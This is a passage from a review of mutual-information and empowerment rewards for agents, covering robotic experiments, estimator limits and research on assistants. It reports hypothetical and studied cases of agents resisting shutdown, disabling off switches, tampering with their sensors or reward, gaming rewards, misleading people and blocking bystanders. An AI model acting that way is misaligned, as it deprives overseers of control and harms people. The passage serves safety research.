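*Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward called MUSIC, which is the mutual information between the position of a robot's gripper and the position of an object. MUSIC is high when the two move together and close to zero when the gripper moves without touching the object, because the object's position then does not vary with the gripper's. If each action corresponded to exactly one gripper position, MUSIC would equal the mutual information between actions and the object's position, which is effective empowerment with a sensor that detects only the object.

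With no task reward, the simulated arm learned to push and slide objects and even to pick them up. The researchers then tested combinations of rewards on two tasks, pushing an object to a target and picking it up and placing it at a target. One of the other rewards, DISCERN, uses mutual information between the state and the current goal:

| Rewards used | Success at pushing | Success at pick-and-place |
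|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 7.94% | 4.23% |
| Task reward | 11.65% | 4.21% |
| Task reward and DISCERN | 21.15% | 4.28% |
| Task reward, DISCERN and MUSIC | 95.15% | 48.91% |

The last two rows differ only in MUSIC, so the comparison is strong evidence that rewarding control of the object can make a task with sparse rewards learnable. The paper also tested MUSIC as pretraining, as an added reward, and as a guide to which past experiences the agent should learn from. All three sped up learning compared with the task reward alone, and adding the rewards worked best overall. Using MUSIC only to select experiences leaves the reward unchanged, so it gives the agent no incentive to loiter.

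MUSIC's mutual information estimator also transferred between tasks. After training on pick-and-place, it still sped up learning on pushing and sliding, although less than an estimator trained on the task itself. This is some of the more direct evidence for reusing a task-independent reward, but all these tasks involve moving one object with the same arm.

Choosing the variables specifies much of the task. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020) call the object's position the "goal state" in *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work. They define the goal state as the variable that the agent is interested in, and add that the designer controls how to split the state. This choice therefore brings in task knowledge, as the choice of the cart's sensor did.

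A designer with that knowledge could have written a task-specific bonus instead. Zhao, Gao and colleagues tried rewarding the gripper for being close to the object, and the arm approached the object but barely touched it. MUSIC did better, but the proximity bonus is a weak alternative, since an obvious next step would be to reward moving the object closer to its target.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) combined a sparse task reward with one-step effective empowerment in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*. They counted only effects on the object, so the robot could not earn the empowerment reward by waving its arm. An untrained arm rarely touches the object, which gives the estimator almost no examples of actions that control it. They therefore began with a high weight on a prediction-error reward and shifted the weight to empowerment during training.

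In three lifting tasks with one robot, agents trained on the task reward alone earned almost no reward. Combining the task reward with empowerment led to faster learning and higher lifting rewards than two curiosity rewards did, both in these tasks and in a fourth with a different robot. The advantage was greatest with cylinders and spheres, which roll away when the arm knocks them. Only the agents trained with empowerment learned to pick up the cylinder from above without first knocking it over. This fits the difference between curiosity and empowerment, because a rolling object is hard to predict but the agent has little control over it.

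One experiment compared empowerment with hindsight experience replay on a pick-and-place task. Hindsight experience replay learns from failed attempts by treating the place the object reached as if it had been the goal. It learned faster at first but levelled off at a success rate of about 50 per cent, and none of its 10 runs reached 60 per cent. With empowerment, 3 of 10 runs reached about 100 per cent, which is too few to be reliable. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

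Dai and colleagues explain the plateau by noting that half the targets in this standard task are on the table, so an arm that can only push succeeds about half the time. MUSIC's 48.91 per cent on the task of the same name is a large improvement on 4.28 per cent, but for the same reason it does not by itself show that the arm had learned to place objects in the air.

Both experiments needed adjustments for particular tasks. Dai and colleagues increased the weight of the task reward for the cylinder and for the second robot, and used whichever estimator of mutual information worked best on each robot. These adjustments are probably less work than writing a detailed reward for every task, but a fair comparison with a hand-designed reward would have to count them.

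## How a mutual-information reward can be met without useful behaviour

An agent can score highly on a mutual-information reward and still do nothing useful. The program may have estimated the mutual information wrongly, or the estimate may be right but the agent controls or learns something that nobody needs. The agent may also have altered the sensors or memory that the program uses to compute the reward. A better estimator helps only with the first problem.

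### How much information a sample can certify

Outside small simulated worlds, a program has to estimate mutual information from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what any such estimate can guarantee. They consider a *high-confidence lower bound*, a number computed from N samples that is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. For 50 or more samples, they show that this number will, with probability at least 0.96, be no greater than

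2 ln N + 5 nats

To certify 30 nats, a program therefore needs at least 270,000 samples, and to certify 100 nats it needs about 4 × 10²⁰.

The limit is stricter for methods that treat mutual information like the divergence between any two distributions, in this case real pairs (x, y) and shuffled pairs. From N samples, such methods can certify at most ln N nats, so certifying 30 nats takes e³⁰, or about 10¹³, samples. A robot recording 1,000 samples a second would need about 340 years to collect them.

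Let P be the distribution of real pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs. The proof replaces Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so D(P ‖ mixture) is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture include none drawn from P, and they are then distributed exactly like samples from Q. An estimator that certified a lower bound above ln N on D(P ‖ Q) would therefore too often certify the same bound on D(P ‖ mixture), where it is false.

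This contradicts Belghazi and others, who introduced the *mutual information neural estimator* (MINE) in 2018 and claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in its proof, which applied an inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of such a variable.

The theorems assume no knowledge of the distribution. In skill discovery, the program draws the labels from a distribution it is given, so H(Z) is known exactly and the program has to estimate only how well the discriminator predicts them. McAllester and Stratos show that this estimate does not have the same limitation. MUSIC lacks this advantage because it relates the positions of a gripper and an object, and the program does not draw either position from a known distribution.

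Contrastive estimators have a ceiling of their own. The best known, InfoNCE, gives a learned function T one true partner for x among K candidates, and measures how well T picks it out:

log₂ K + E[log₂ (e^T(x,y) / Σ e^T(x,yⱼ))]

The sum includes the true partner, so the fraction is at most 1 and its logarithm at most 0. With 256 candidates, the estimate therefore cannot exceed 8 bits, however much information the two variables share.

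Once an estimate of mutual information is near its ceiling, further control adds almost no reward. Suppose a scene contains ten objects, each in one of 16 places, and an agent can arrange them all, which gives 40 bits. The positions of three objects are enough to pick the true scene out of 256 random ones 94 per cent of the time. Attending to the other seven could raise the estimate by only about 0.06 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives this kind of explanation for why networks that learn to match video frames represent only a few of the objects in them.

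### Why a lower bound understates the reward

A valid lower bound on mutual information can only underestimate it, which is safer than overestimating it. In skill discovery, a discriminator whose predicted label probabilities differ from the true ones can only lower the average reward. If ten skills earn an average of 2 nats, their states therefore carry at least 2 nats of information about the label. A learned model of human preferences has no such guarantee, since an agent may find behaviour that the model scores far too highly.

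The discriminator's estimate is guaranteed not to exceed the true mutual information only on average, and only over states it has not trained on. If camera noise makes every image unique, a large discriminator could memorize the skill label for each training image. It would then award 2.30 nats on those images even if all ten skills behaved identically. An estimate that is too low can also mislead an agent if the error is larger in some places than in others, as when the discriminator has not yet learned to recognize skills in a new room.

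MINE can overstate the information even on new samples. Its formula is

E[T(x,y)] − ln E′[e^T(x,y)]

where E′ is the average over shuffled pairs. With exact averages this is a lower bound, but a program takes the logarithm of an average over a small batch. Suppose e^T is 1 for almost all shuffled pairs and 1,001 for one in a thousand. The true average is 2, so the program should subtract ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But 90 per cent of batches of 100 pairs contain no rare pair, and for those it subtracts nothing. Over all batches, the estimate is on average 0.46 nats too high.

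The rare pairs also make the estimate unstable. Song and Ermon (2019) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that under some conditions the variance of estimators such as MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In their experiments, existing estimators also failed basic consistency checks. For example, processing data should not increase the information, and the information in independent parts should add up. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) reports the same exponential variance for NWJ, a related estimator that avoids MINE's upward bias. *On the Effectiveness of Hybrid Mutual Information Estimation* (2023) describes limiting the values T can take, which controls the variance but adds some bias.

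McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropy estimates. This can give realistic values when mutual information is large, but the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. A poor model of X makes X look more uncertain than it is, and the excess counts as information. If the cart spends equal time in each of four cells, but the model gives cell 1 a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the estimate of H(X) is 2.62 bits instead of 2. An agent could then receive an extra 0.62 bits of reward only because the program models its movements badly.

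| Estimator | Average estimate on new samples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator or decoder, with known label or action probabilities | Never too high | Too low where the learned model is poor |
| InfoNCE | Never too high | Stops at the logarithm of the number of candidates |
| NWJ | Never too high | Very variable when the information is large |
| MINE, from small batches | Can be too high | Very variable when the information is large |
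| Difference of two estimated entropies | Can be too high or too low | No guarantee in either direction |

Newer estimators have not solved the problem. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds on synthetic data and on real images with known mutual information, and found that none was best in every case. Diffusion-based estimators avoid the ceilings in theory but need more computation. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), an audit that used protein language models, InfoNCE estimates changed sign from one random seed to another, despite the method's reputation for low variance. Even if the formula for a mutual-information reward is the same in every environment, a designer may have to choose a new estimator for each.

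### Ten lamps or open ground

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information can lead an agent to useless behaviour. Suppose an agent can move one cell at a time or stay put, and senses its position and a panel of ten lamps. At the panel, it can set one lamp per step. Nothing is random, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes it can tell apart.

Over ten steps at the panel, the agent can produce any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lamp patterns, which gives 10 bits. (Outcomes in which it sets a few lamps and walks away would add to this.) On open ground, too far from the panel to use it within ten steps, the agent can reach at most 2 × 10² + 2 × 10 + 1 = 221 cells, which gives 7.79 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore stay at the panel once it has found it, and will score 10 bits there even if it never lights a lamp.

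A longer horizon strengthens the preference for the lamp panel over open ground. With enough lamps, the number of lamp patterns doubles with each step, while the number of reachable cells grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Over 20 steps, a panel of 20 lamps gives at least 20 bits, and open ground gives at most 9.72.

A better estimator also increases the panel's advantage over open ground. If every outcome is equally likely, an ideal contrastive estimator with 256 candidates gives about 7.8 bits at the panel and 7.1 on open ground, a difference of 0.7 bits. With more candidates, both estimates approach their true values, and the difference grows to 2.2 bits.

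The score is the same whether the lamps are decorations or control the valves of a waterworks. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observe that empowerment measures the precision of control more than its total impact. In their example, an agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Because the agent can only press it or not, the button adds only 1 bit, a tenth of what the lamps offer. An agent also has maximum empowerment if someone is writing down its actions, even if those actions affect nothing else. With five possible actions and ten steps, the notebook could contain any of 9,765,625 records. If the agent can read the notebook, it has 23.2 bits of empowerment and would prefer the notebook to the lamps.

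The other rewards have similar solutions. An agent with 1,024 skill labels can earn the maximum skill reward by displaying each label as a binary number on the lamps, just as a simulated ant can reveal its label by its pose. An agent rewarded for information gain could read a long printed table of random digits. The digits are fixed, so the agent can learn them, unlike the pictures on a noisy television. If its model has a parameter for each digit, each new digit provides up to 3.32 bits. The reward is correct, because the agent is learning facts about its world, but few tasks need those facts.

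Ozair and colleagues cite a real example of such shortcuts from networks trained to predict the relative position of two patches of a photograph. The task was meant to teach the networks to recognize objects, but they could solve it from the colour fringes that a camera lens produces. Researchers removed the fringes by converting the patches to greyscale, and put gaps between the patches to hide lines and textures that continue across them. Ozair and colleagues note that finding such shortcuts takes expert knowledge and that some may remain. They propose replacing the divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, as METRA later did for skills.

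### Writing to the sensors

The definition of empowerment does not require an agent's actions to affect its sensors by changing the outside world, though a designer who rewards empowerment may intend this. For example, a robot that can lower a screen in front of its camera and show any of 1,024 pictures on it has 10 bits of empowerment over a single step, even if it can't affect anything else.

Memory can also let an agent earn the reward without useful behaviour. Salge and colleagues include an internal memory in their model of an agent, but they measure empowerment at the sensors. If a designer also counts memory as an observation, an agent can gain 10 bits by writing a ten-digit binary number to it. If the agent can do this only at one terminal, the reward draws it there. In skill discovery, an agent that can write to the discriminator's input could write its skill label there.

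The general argument predates most of these methods. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes the *delusion box* of Ring and Orseau, a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Suppose the box gives a constant reward of 1, while the agent can earn an average of r, less than 1, without it. If P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most

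rP + (1 − P)

When r is 0.8, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 0.83, and it can raise P by exploring. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about agents that seek a goal and agents that try to predict their next observation. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

Ring and Orseau argue that their fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, will not consistently use the box. Its utility is higher when its history of observations was less probable in advance. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that if the box runs ordinary code without randomness, the agent may find the outside world harder to predict than observations it has produced itself. An agent rewarded for ideal information gain has a similar reason to look outside, because it learns nothing from an observation it knows it chose.

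An agent that maximizes empowerment has the opposite incentive. None of the four agents does this, but the same reasoning applies. If the box can show any black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, the agent can choose among 2⁴⁰⁰ observations. This gives it 400 bits of empowerment in one step, at least as much as the outside world could give it through the same camera.

Task rewards can encourage a different kind of tampering. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for an office free of messes and disables its own vision so that it won't find any. Disabling its vision would reduce that robot's visual empowerment to zero. A designer who has prevented a robot from switching off its camera may therefore still need to prevent it from controlling what the camera shows.

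This has been argued but not observed for mutual-information rewards. Hibbard discusses hypothetical agents, as do Amodei and colleagues, and neither reports a trained agent that earned such a reward by altering its sensors. In METR's tests, a language model gamed automatic checks, but those checks scored tasks, not mutual information. Most experiments with mutual-information rewards have used simulators in which the agent could not access the program that computes its reward, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about agents that can.

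Hibbard proposes to solve this by defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the environment, not its raw observations. For empowerment, this would mean measuring the mutual information between actions and the modelled positions of real objects. The agent would then get no reward for showing a picture of a moved box, provided its model represented the image as a picture. But the designer must specify which parts of the model count, and Hibbard acknowledges that this requires assumptions about the environment. He supports the approach with two examples, not a general proof.

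### Skills that disturb other things

An agent may control what its designer had in mind while damaging other things, and skill discovery can even reward the damage. Suppose a robot has two skill labels and shares a room with a vase. If it breaks the vase under label A and leaves it alone under label B, the damage is permanent, so every later state reveals the label and both skills earn the full 0.69 nats per step for the rest of the episode.

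Empowerment gives an agent near a vase some reason to spare it, because an intact vase leaves the agent the choice of breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that penalizing empowerment to limit an agent's influence might lead the agent to break the vase now, so that it no longer had the option.

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, penalize such damage directly. Their method requires a state that the designer has already divided into variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up each tool. Each skill has one or more target variables. A change to any other variable is a *side effect*, and the reward for a skill is

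(skill reward for the target variables) − (penalty for changes to the others)

An earlier method, DUSDi, rewarded mutual information between a skill and its target, and penalized mutual information between the skill and the other variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues use the example of a robot arm and a cup of coffee to explain why this fails. If every gripper skill knocks the cup over, the cup's state does not depend on which skill the robot used, so the penalty is zero. If there are two such skills and one changes so that it leaves the cup alone, the cup's state identifies the skill and the penalty rises to 1 bit. The objective therefore penalizes making one skill careful, although the penalty would be zero if both were careful.

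The researchers applied their penalty to VIC, DIAYN and LSD in three small grid worlds, with 16 skills each. In the first, four rooms contained four tools. They measured the share of states that an agent could reach by running skills one after another, and calculated the area under that curve as the number of skills increased:

| Method | Original | Focused | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 | 5.3 times |
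| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 | 3.0 times |

DUSDi covered about as much as the focused versions, so the improvement probably came from aiming skills at separate variables rather than from the penalty. The penalty mattered in the other two worlds. In one, the agent had to gather resources without trampling three plants. In the other, MudWorld, it had to cross mud to collect treasure and leave fewer than five muddy cells behind. Across 50 training runs per agent, agents with focused skills did much better in both worlds than those with DUSDi skills. Only agents with focused skills accomplished the MudWorld task, and they failed it when the penalty was removed.

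Colaço Carr and colleagues then trained agents on task rewards that omitted the plants and the muddy cells. Agents with focused skills still spared the plants and kept the floor clean, while the other agents earned the written reward in ways that reduced the intended one. This is good evidence that focused skills can make up for omissions from a task reward, at least in small worlds with a few well-chosen variables.

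The designer has to supply those variables, decide how many skills target each, and choose the strength of the penalty. The penalty also treats every change as undesirable. A focused skill returns to its starting point after picking up a tool, because the agent's position is not a target. In a busier world, the penalty would also count changes that the agent did not cause, so a person drinking coffee would count as much as the robot spilling it. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent penalized for any departure from the initial state will resist natural changes and the actions of others.

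### Judging failure without a task

OpenAI's boat counts as having gamed its reward because its designers wanted it to finish a race. The agent at the lamp panel has no such task and does exactly what its objective specifies, so its behaviour is a failure only by a standard outside that objective.

Researchers can identify a wrong estimate without referring to a task, by comparing it with the true mutual information, calculated exactly in a small world. Whether waiting at the lamp panel is a failure depends on how well the agent performs its later jobs. It is a failure if those jobs are deliveries, but not if they involve setting lamps. Whether a side effect is a failure depends on what somebody wants left alone, which in MudWorld includes the floor.

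When an agent alters its sensors, we have to decide which route from action to observation the designer meant to reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about task rewards with a grid world of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting the user, and it can change how much rocks and diamonds are worth by standing on certain tiles. The best policy under the observed reward is to make both valuable and collect both. This counts as tampering only if the designer has declared that those tiles represent the reward function and that the agent should not touch them, since the states, actions and rewards alone do not determine whether it is tampering.

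Such a declaration is harder to write for skill discovery, because the agent is supposed to change its own reward. It can train the discriminator to recognize its skills by walking to a different corner for each skill or by writing each skill's label to a file. A designer who wants to allow the first and forbid the second has to specify which parts of the world the agent may use to encode the label.

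## Seeking influence, and increasing the influence of others

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may come into conflict with people even if it estimates the reward correctly and leaves its sensors alone. People may want to switch it off, and the reward gives it a reason to stop them:

1. The agent prefers states in which its actions have more influence on what it observes.
2. Once someone has switched it off, its actions have no influence, so its empowerment is zero.
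3. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, and will do so if it can.

Salge and colleagues make a similar argument about living things. They equate zero empowerment with death, and write that maximizing empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". This supports empowerment as a theory of animal behaviour, but the same drive would be dangerous in a machine that people need to be able to stop.

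### Being switched off

Suppose the cart is in the open yard, where it has 2 bits of empowerment, and a worker will switch it off after 10 steps. If empowerment is its only reward and the discount factor is 0.99, it receives a total discounted reward of 19.1 before the shutdown. If it could instead spend the first five steps disabling the switch, receiving no reward during them, its total would be 190.2.

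A greedy agent with a short horizon would be slower to react. If it compares states by what it could do in the next three steps, a shutdown ten steps away does not affect its scores, but a possible shutdown within those three steps does. If the worker has a 25 per cent chance of switching the cart off before its next reading, whatever the cart does, the cart's one-step empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.5 because a blank reading carries no information about the command, and the cart would then prefer to be out of her reach.

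Shortening the horizon does little to weaken the drive to seek influence in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The horizon limits how many steps ahead each empowerment value covers, but the agent maximizes the sum of those values over all later steps, so it would still lose every later reward if it were switched off.

The second premise also depends on the agent's model and sensors. An agent that learns only from experience and has never been shut down may not predict that a shutdown would end its influence. An agent might even value an off switch that it can press itself. If it can reach four places, and a blank sensor reading after shutdown counts as a fifth outcome, the switch raises its empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32, so the agent would try to keep the switch but never use it.

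Other rewards can outweigh or strengthen the incentive to seek influence. The cart waited outside its dock because docking would have ended the episode, and a large enough task reward would have made it dock. If the empowerment bonus is added through potential-based shaping, and shutdown counts as an end state with a potential of 0, the bonus gives the agent no additional reason to resist shutdown, though the task reward may still do so.

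The experimental evidence is indirect. Mohamed and Rezende's simulated agents protected themselves from lava and a predator, but the simulations did not include anyone trying to switch them off.

### Influence as a means and as an end

A robot with an ordinary task reward may also resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish its task if it were off. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that optimal policies tend to seek power under a wide range of rewards. This tendency is an example of *instrumental convergence*, in which agents with different goals pursue the same means.

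Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to room D or right to a hall that leads to rooms A, B and C. It must stay in the first room it enters. If the rewards for the four rooms are independent draws from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times in four. Most such rewards therefore lead the agent to the hall, where it has more options. But a reward for reaching D leads it left, so a result about most rewards may not hold for the one a designer writes.

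An agent that maximizes one-step empowerment also goes right, but then stops in the hall. From there it can reach four places, counting the hall itself, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Entering any room would reduce that to zero. The task-rewarded agent gives up its options to enter the best room, but the empowerment-maximizing agent has no goal beyond having them.

This makes the incentive to stay switched on more persistent than under a task that can be finished, though an open-ended task, such as earning a reward for every step spent upright, can create an equally persistent one. Empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Going from one outcome to two adds 1 bit, and so does going from a million to two million. An agent with a lot of influence would therefore lose much more empowerment by being switched off than it would gain by doubling its influence.

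### Rewarding an assistant for a person's influence

Another approach rewards an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) explain in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that the usual alternative is to infer what the person wants, and that optimizing even a slightly wrong guess can lead to unsafe behaviour. An assistant that unlocks a door can help a person without knowing which room she wants to visit.

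Yang and colleagues write the reward as

I(A_U; S_U | s)

where A_U is the sequence of actions that the user takes over the next few steps and S_U is the state she reaches. The assistant's own actions affect the reward by changing the state s from which she acts.

Du and others proposed this kind of reward in 2020 as an addition to an assistant's other rewards. Their method, AvE, uses a proxy for empowerment that is easier to calculate: it simulates a person moving at random from the current state and measures the variance of the states where she ends up. The proxy can rank situations differently from empowerment. If she can reach only the two ends of a corridor, at positions 0 and 10, she has 1 bit of empowerment and the variance is 25. If she can reach positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, she has 2 bits but the variance is only 1.25. The variance is also high if wind carries her to either end at random,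 even though she has no control over where she ends up.

Myers and others (2024) returned to mutual information and used effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. They estimated it with a contrastive method, which works on larger problems than simulating many possible futures does. But if a person always turns right, her effective empowerment is zero no matter how many doors are open, so the assistant gets no reward for keeping the other doors open.

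Yang and colleagues report that both methods produced helpful assistants, but these experiments generally used simple grid worlds or video games and paired one assistant with one simulated person. They are good evidence that an assistant can help in such settings without inferring a goal, but they do not show how it would treat anyone other than the person it helps.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

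*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often start well but continue past the point where the programmer would have chosen something different, so she has to fix the result. The researchers reasoned that a programmer has little influence while she is writing predictable code, because her next words carry little information about the finished program. An assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when she has a real choice to make.

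Their method, Empower, trains the assistant on programs that people have already written. For each program, it does the following:

1. It cuts the program at a random point and keeps the text before the cut as the starting state.
2. A separate language model calculates the probability of the next word or symbol, then of the next two together, and so on.
3. The method selects the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
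4. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and then stop.

If the threshold is 0.25 and the next five symbols have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the first four have a combined probability of 0.45, while all five have 0.14. The assistant therefore learns to write four symbols and leave the fifth to the programmer.

Empower uses a single estimate of uncertainty to select examples for the model to imitate. It does not use mutual information as a reward in reinforcement learning. Ellis and colleagues derive a connection to empowerment, but only under certain assumptions and as an approximate upper bound.

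They first tested the assistant with another language model playing the programmer. On difficult programming problems, assistants trained with Empower increased the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over assistants trained by ordinary imitation. With one assistant, a small Llama model, the share of problems solved at the first attempt was more than double that with the strongest alternative.

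In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. An assistant could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only obvious code, so the participants' preference and the simulated programmer's success are stronger evidence that the assistant helped.

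The tests covered only competitive programming, where problems have clear specifications. The method also gets information about people's goals from its training data, since programmers wrote the code in it to accomplish something. And predictable code can still involve a decision. If nearly everyone sorts a list in ascending order, the assistant may complete the line that way even for a programmer who wanted descending order.

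### When helping one person restricts another

Yang and colleagues tested how such an assistant affects a *bystander*, a second person it has not been told to help. They built grid worlds, called Disempower-Grid, in which an assistant can move boxes while a user and a bystander each try to reach a goal. Each person earns a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal and loses nothing when the other succeeds. Both can stand on the same goal at once.

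To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each possible first action, simulates everyone moving randomly for the rest of a three-step period, and records where the person ends up. It then calculates the mutual information between the first action and the final position. This estimate is a lower bound on empowerment. Yang and colleagues call such random-movement estimates a lower bound on effective empowerment, but that cannot be right in general, because the estimate can be above zero even for the person who always turns right, whose effective empowerment is zero.

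In their first example grids, the researchers trained assistants on four measures of the user's influence or choice, including empowerment and the AvE variance. In a grid with a narrow hallway, assistants trained on each of the four measures blocked the bystander's way with a box while helping the user.

In the revised version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, they generated 400 random layouts on 5-by-5 grids, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The user always started with boxes close by that could trap them. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if their empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random:

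| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered by the empowerment assistant | Bystander disempowered by the goal-inference assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two assistants are statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to do this. The results don't show that the problem is specific to empowerment, because the goal-inference assistant disempowered the bystander at least as often.

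The assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant did not move it, although it could move any box. This counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. Someone who thinks an assistant only has to avoid making bystanders worse off might not count it.

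Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose that, after discounting, the trained assistant takes three more actions than the random one that increase the user's empowerment but reduce the bystander's, each by at least 0.5 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another.

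The researchers then rewarded an assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts, which varied the positions of the goals and of a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The rates were much lower in the 400 random layouts, so this proportion is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

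In those 106 layouts, the joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the other 48 per cent. Across all 106, it significantly increased the bystander's reward and significantly reduced the user's. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much an assistant owes to people other than its user. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, but point out that no weighting is obviously correct. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take.

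These experiments show that an assistant can restrict one person by helping another even when the two are not competing. The grids were tiny and the simulated people followed fixed rules, so the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in a home or hospital. A real bystander could also object, or learn to avoid the assistant.

### Sharing power among people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace the sum with an aggregate that protects the least powerful. They also replace channel capacity with a measure of how well a person could achieve a wide range of possible goals. For each goal g, they define her capability C(g) as the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, discounted for delay. Her *individual power* is

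I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. The exponent gives more weight to goals that she can achieve reliably. With ζ at 2, two goals that she could certainly achieve give her 1 bit of power, whereas four goals with an even chance each give 0 bits.

The power of everyone together at a given time is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum now runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets the strength of the protection for those with little power. Suppose that blocking a hallway would raise a user's power from 2 bits to 4 and reduce a bystander's from 2 bits to 1. The sum rises from 4 bits to 5, so an assistant that maximizes the sum would block the hallway. With ξ at 1, P falls from 1 to 0.83, so an assistant that maximizes P would leave it open. If ξ is 3, no increase in the power of seven people who have 1 bit each can compensate for taking the last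 bit from an eighth.

Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from *axioms*, conditions they think any such measure should satisfy. For example, transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should increase the total, as long as their ranking does not reverse. They acknowledge that some conditions, particularly those about inequality, may look extreme. They then combine P over time and over uncertain futures. Their robot usually chooses actions that score well, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one, because the formula may omit something important about power.

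Their measure also allows for *bounded rationality*, meaning that people make mistakes and have limited ability to compare options. Channel capacity always favours offering a person more distinguishable outcomes, however confusing the choice becomes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, she is less likely to pick the option she wants as the list grows, and the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

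where β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the robot offers about 19 options. For similar reasons, it sometimes asks her to confirm a command. If she makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time and her discount factor is 0.99, it asks for one confirmation before obeying.

The same reasoning applies to the off switch. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that helps a person and can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help if she used it. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects her to use the buttons too often or to lose too much power during a pause. A robot that values only people's power may therefore still resist being destroyed, so that it can keep helping them. People could find that motive harder to object to, but the robot could still be just as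 hard to override.

To pursue this objective, the robot needs a set of possible goals, a model of how people would pursue each of them, and a model of how the world responds, but it does not need to know what anyone wants. If these models are wrong, the robot may calculate that it is empowering people when it is not. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate, or that it might gain more power than the people it serves by making discoveries only it can understand. Their paper contains proofs about simple situations and informal predictions about others, but no experiments, and they call for independent attempts to find failures.

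### Influence without the ability to reach a goal

The choice between these measures matters only if a person can have high empowerment without being able to do what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues investigate this with a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happens.

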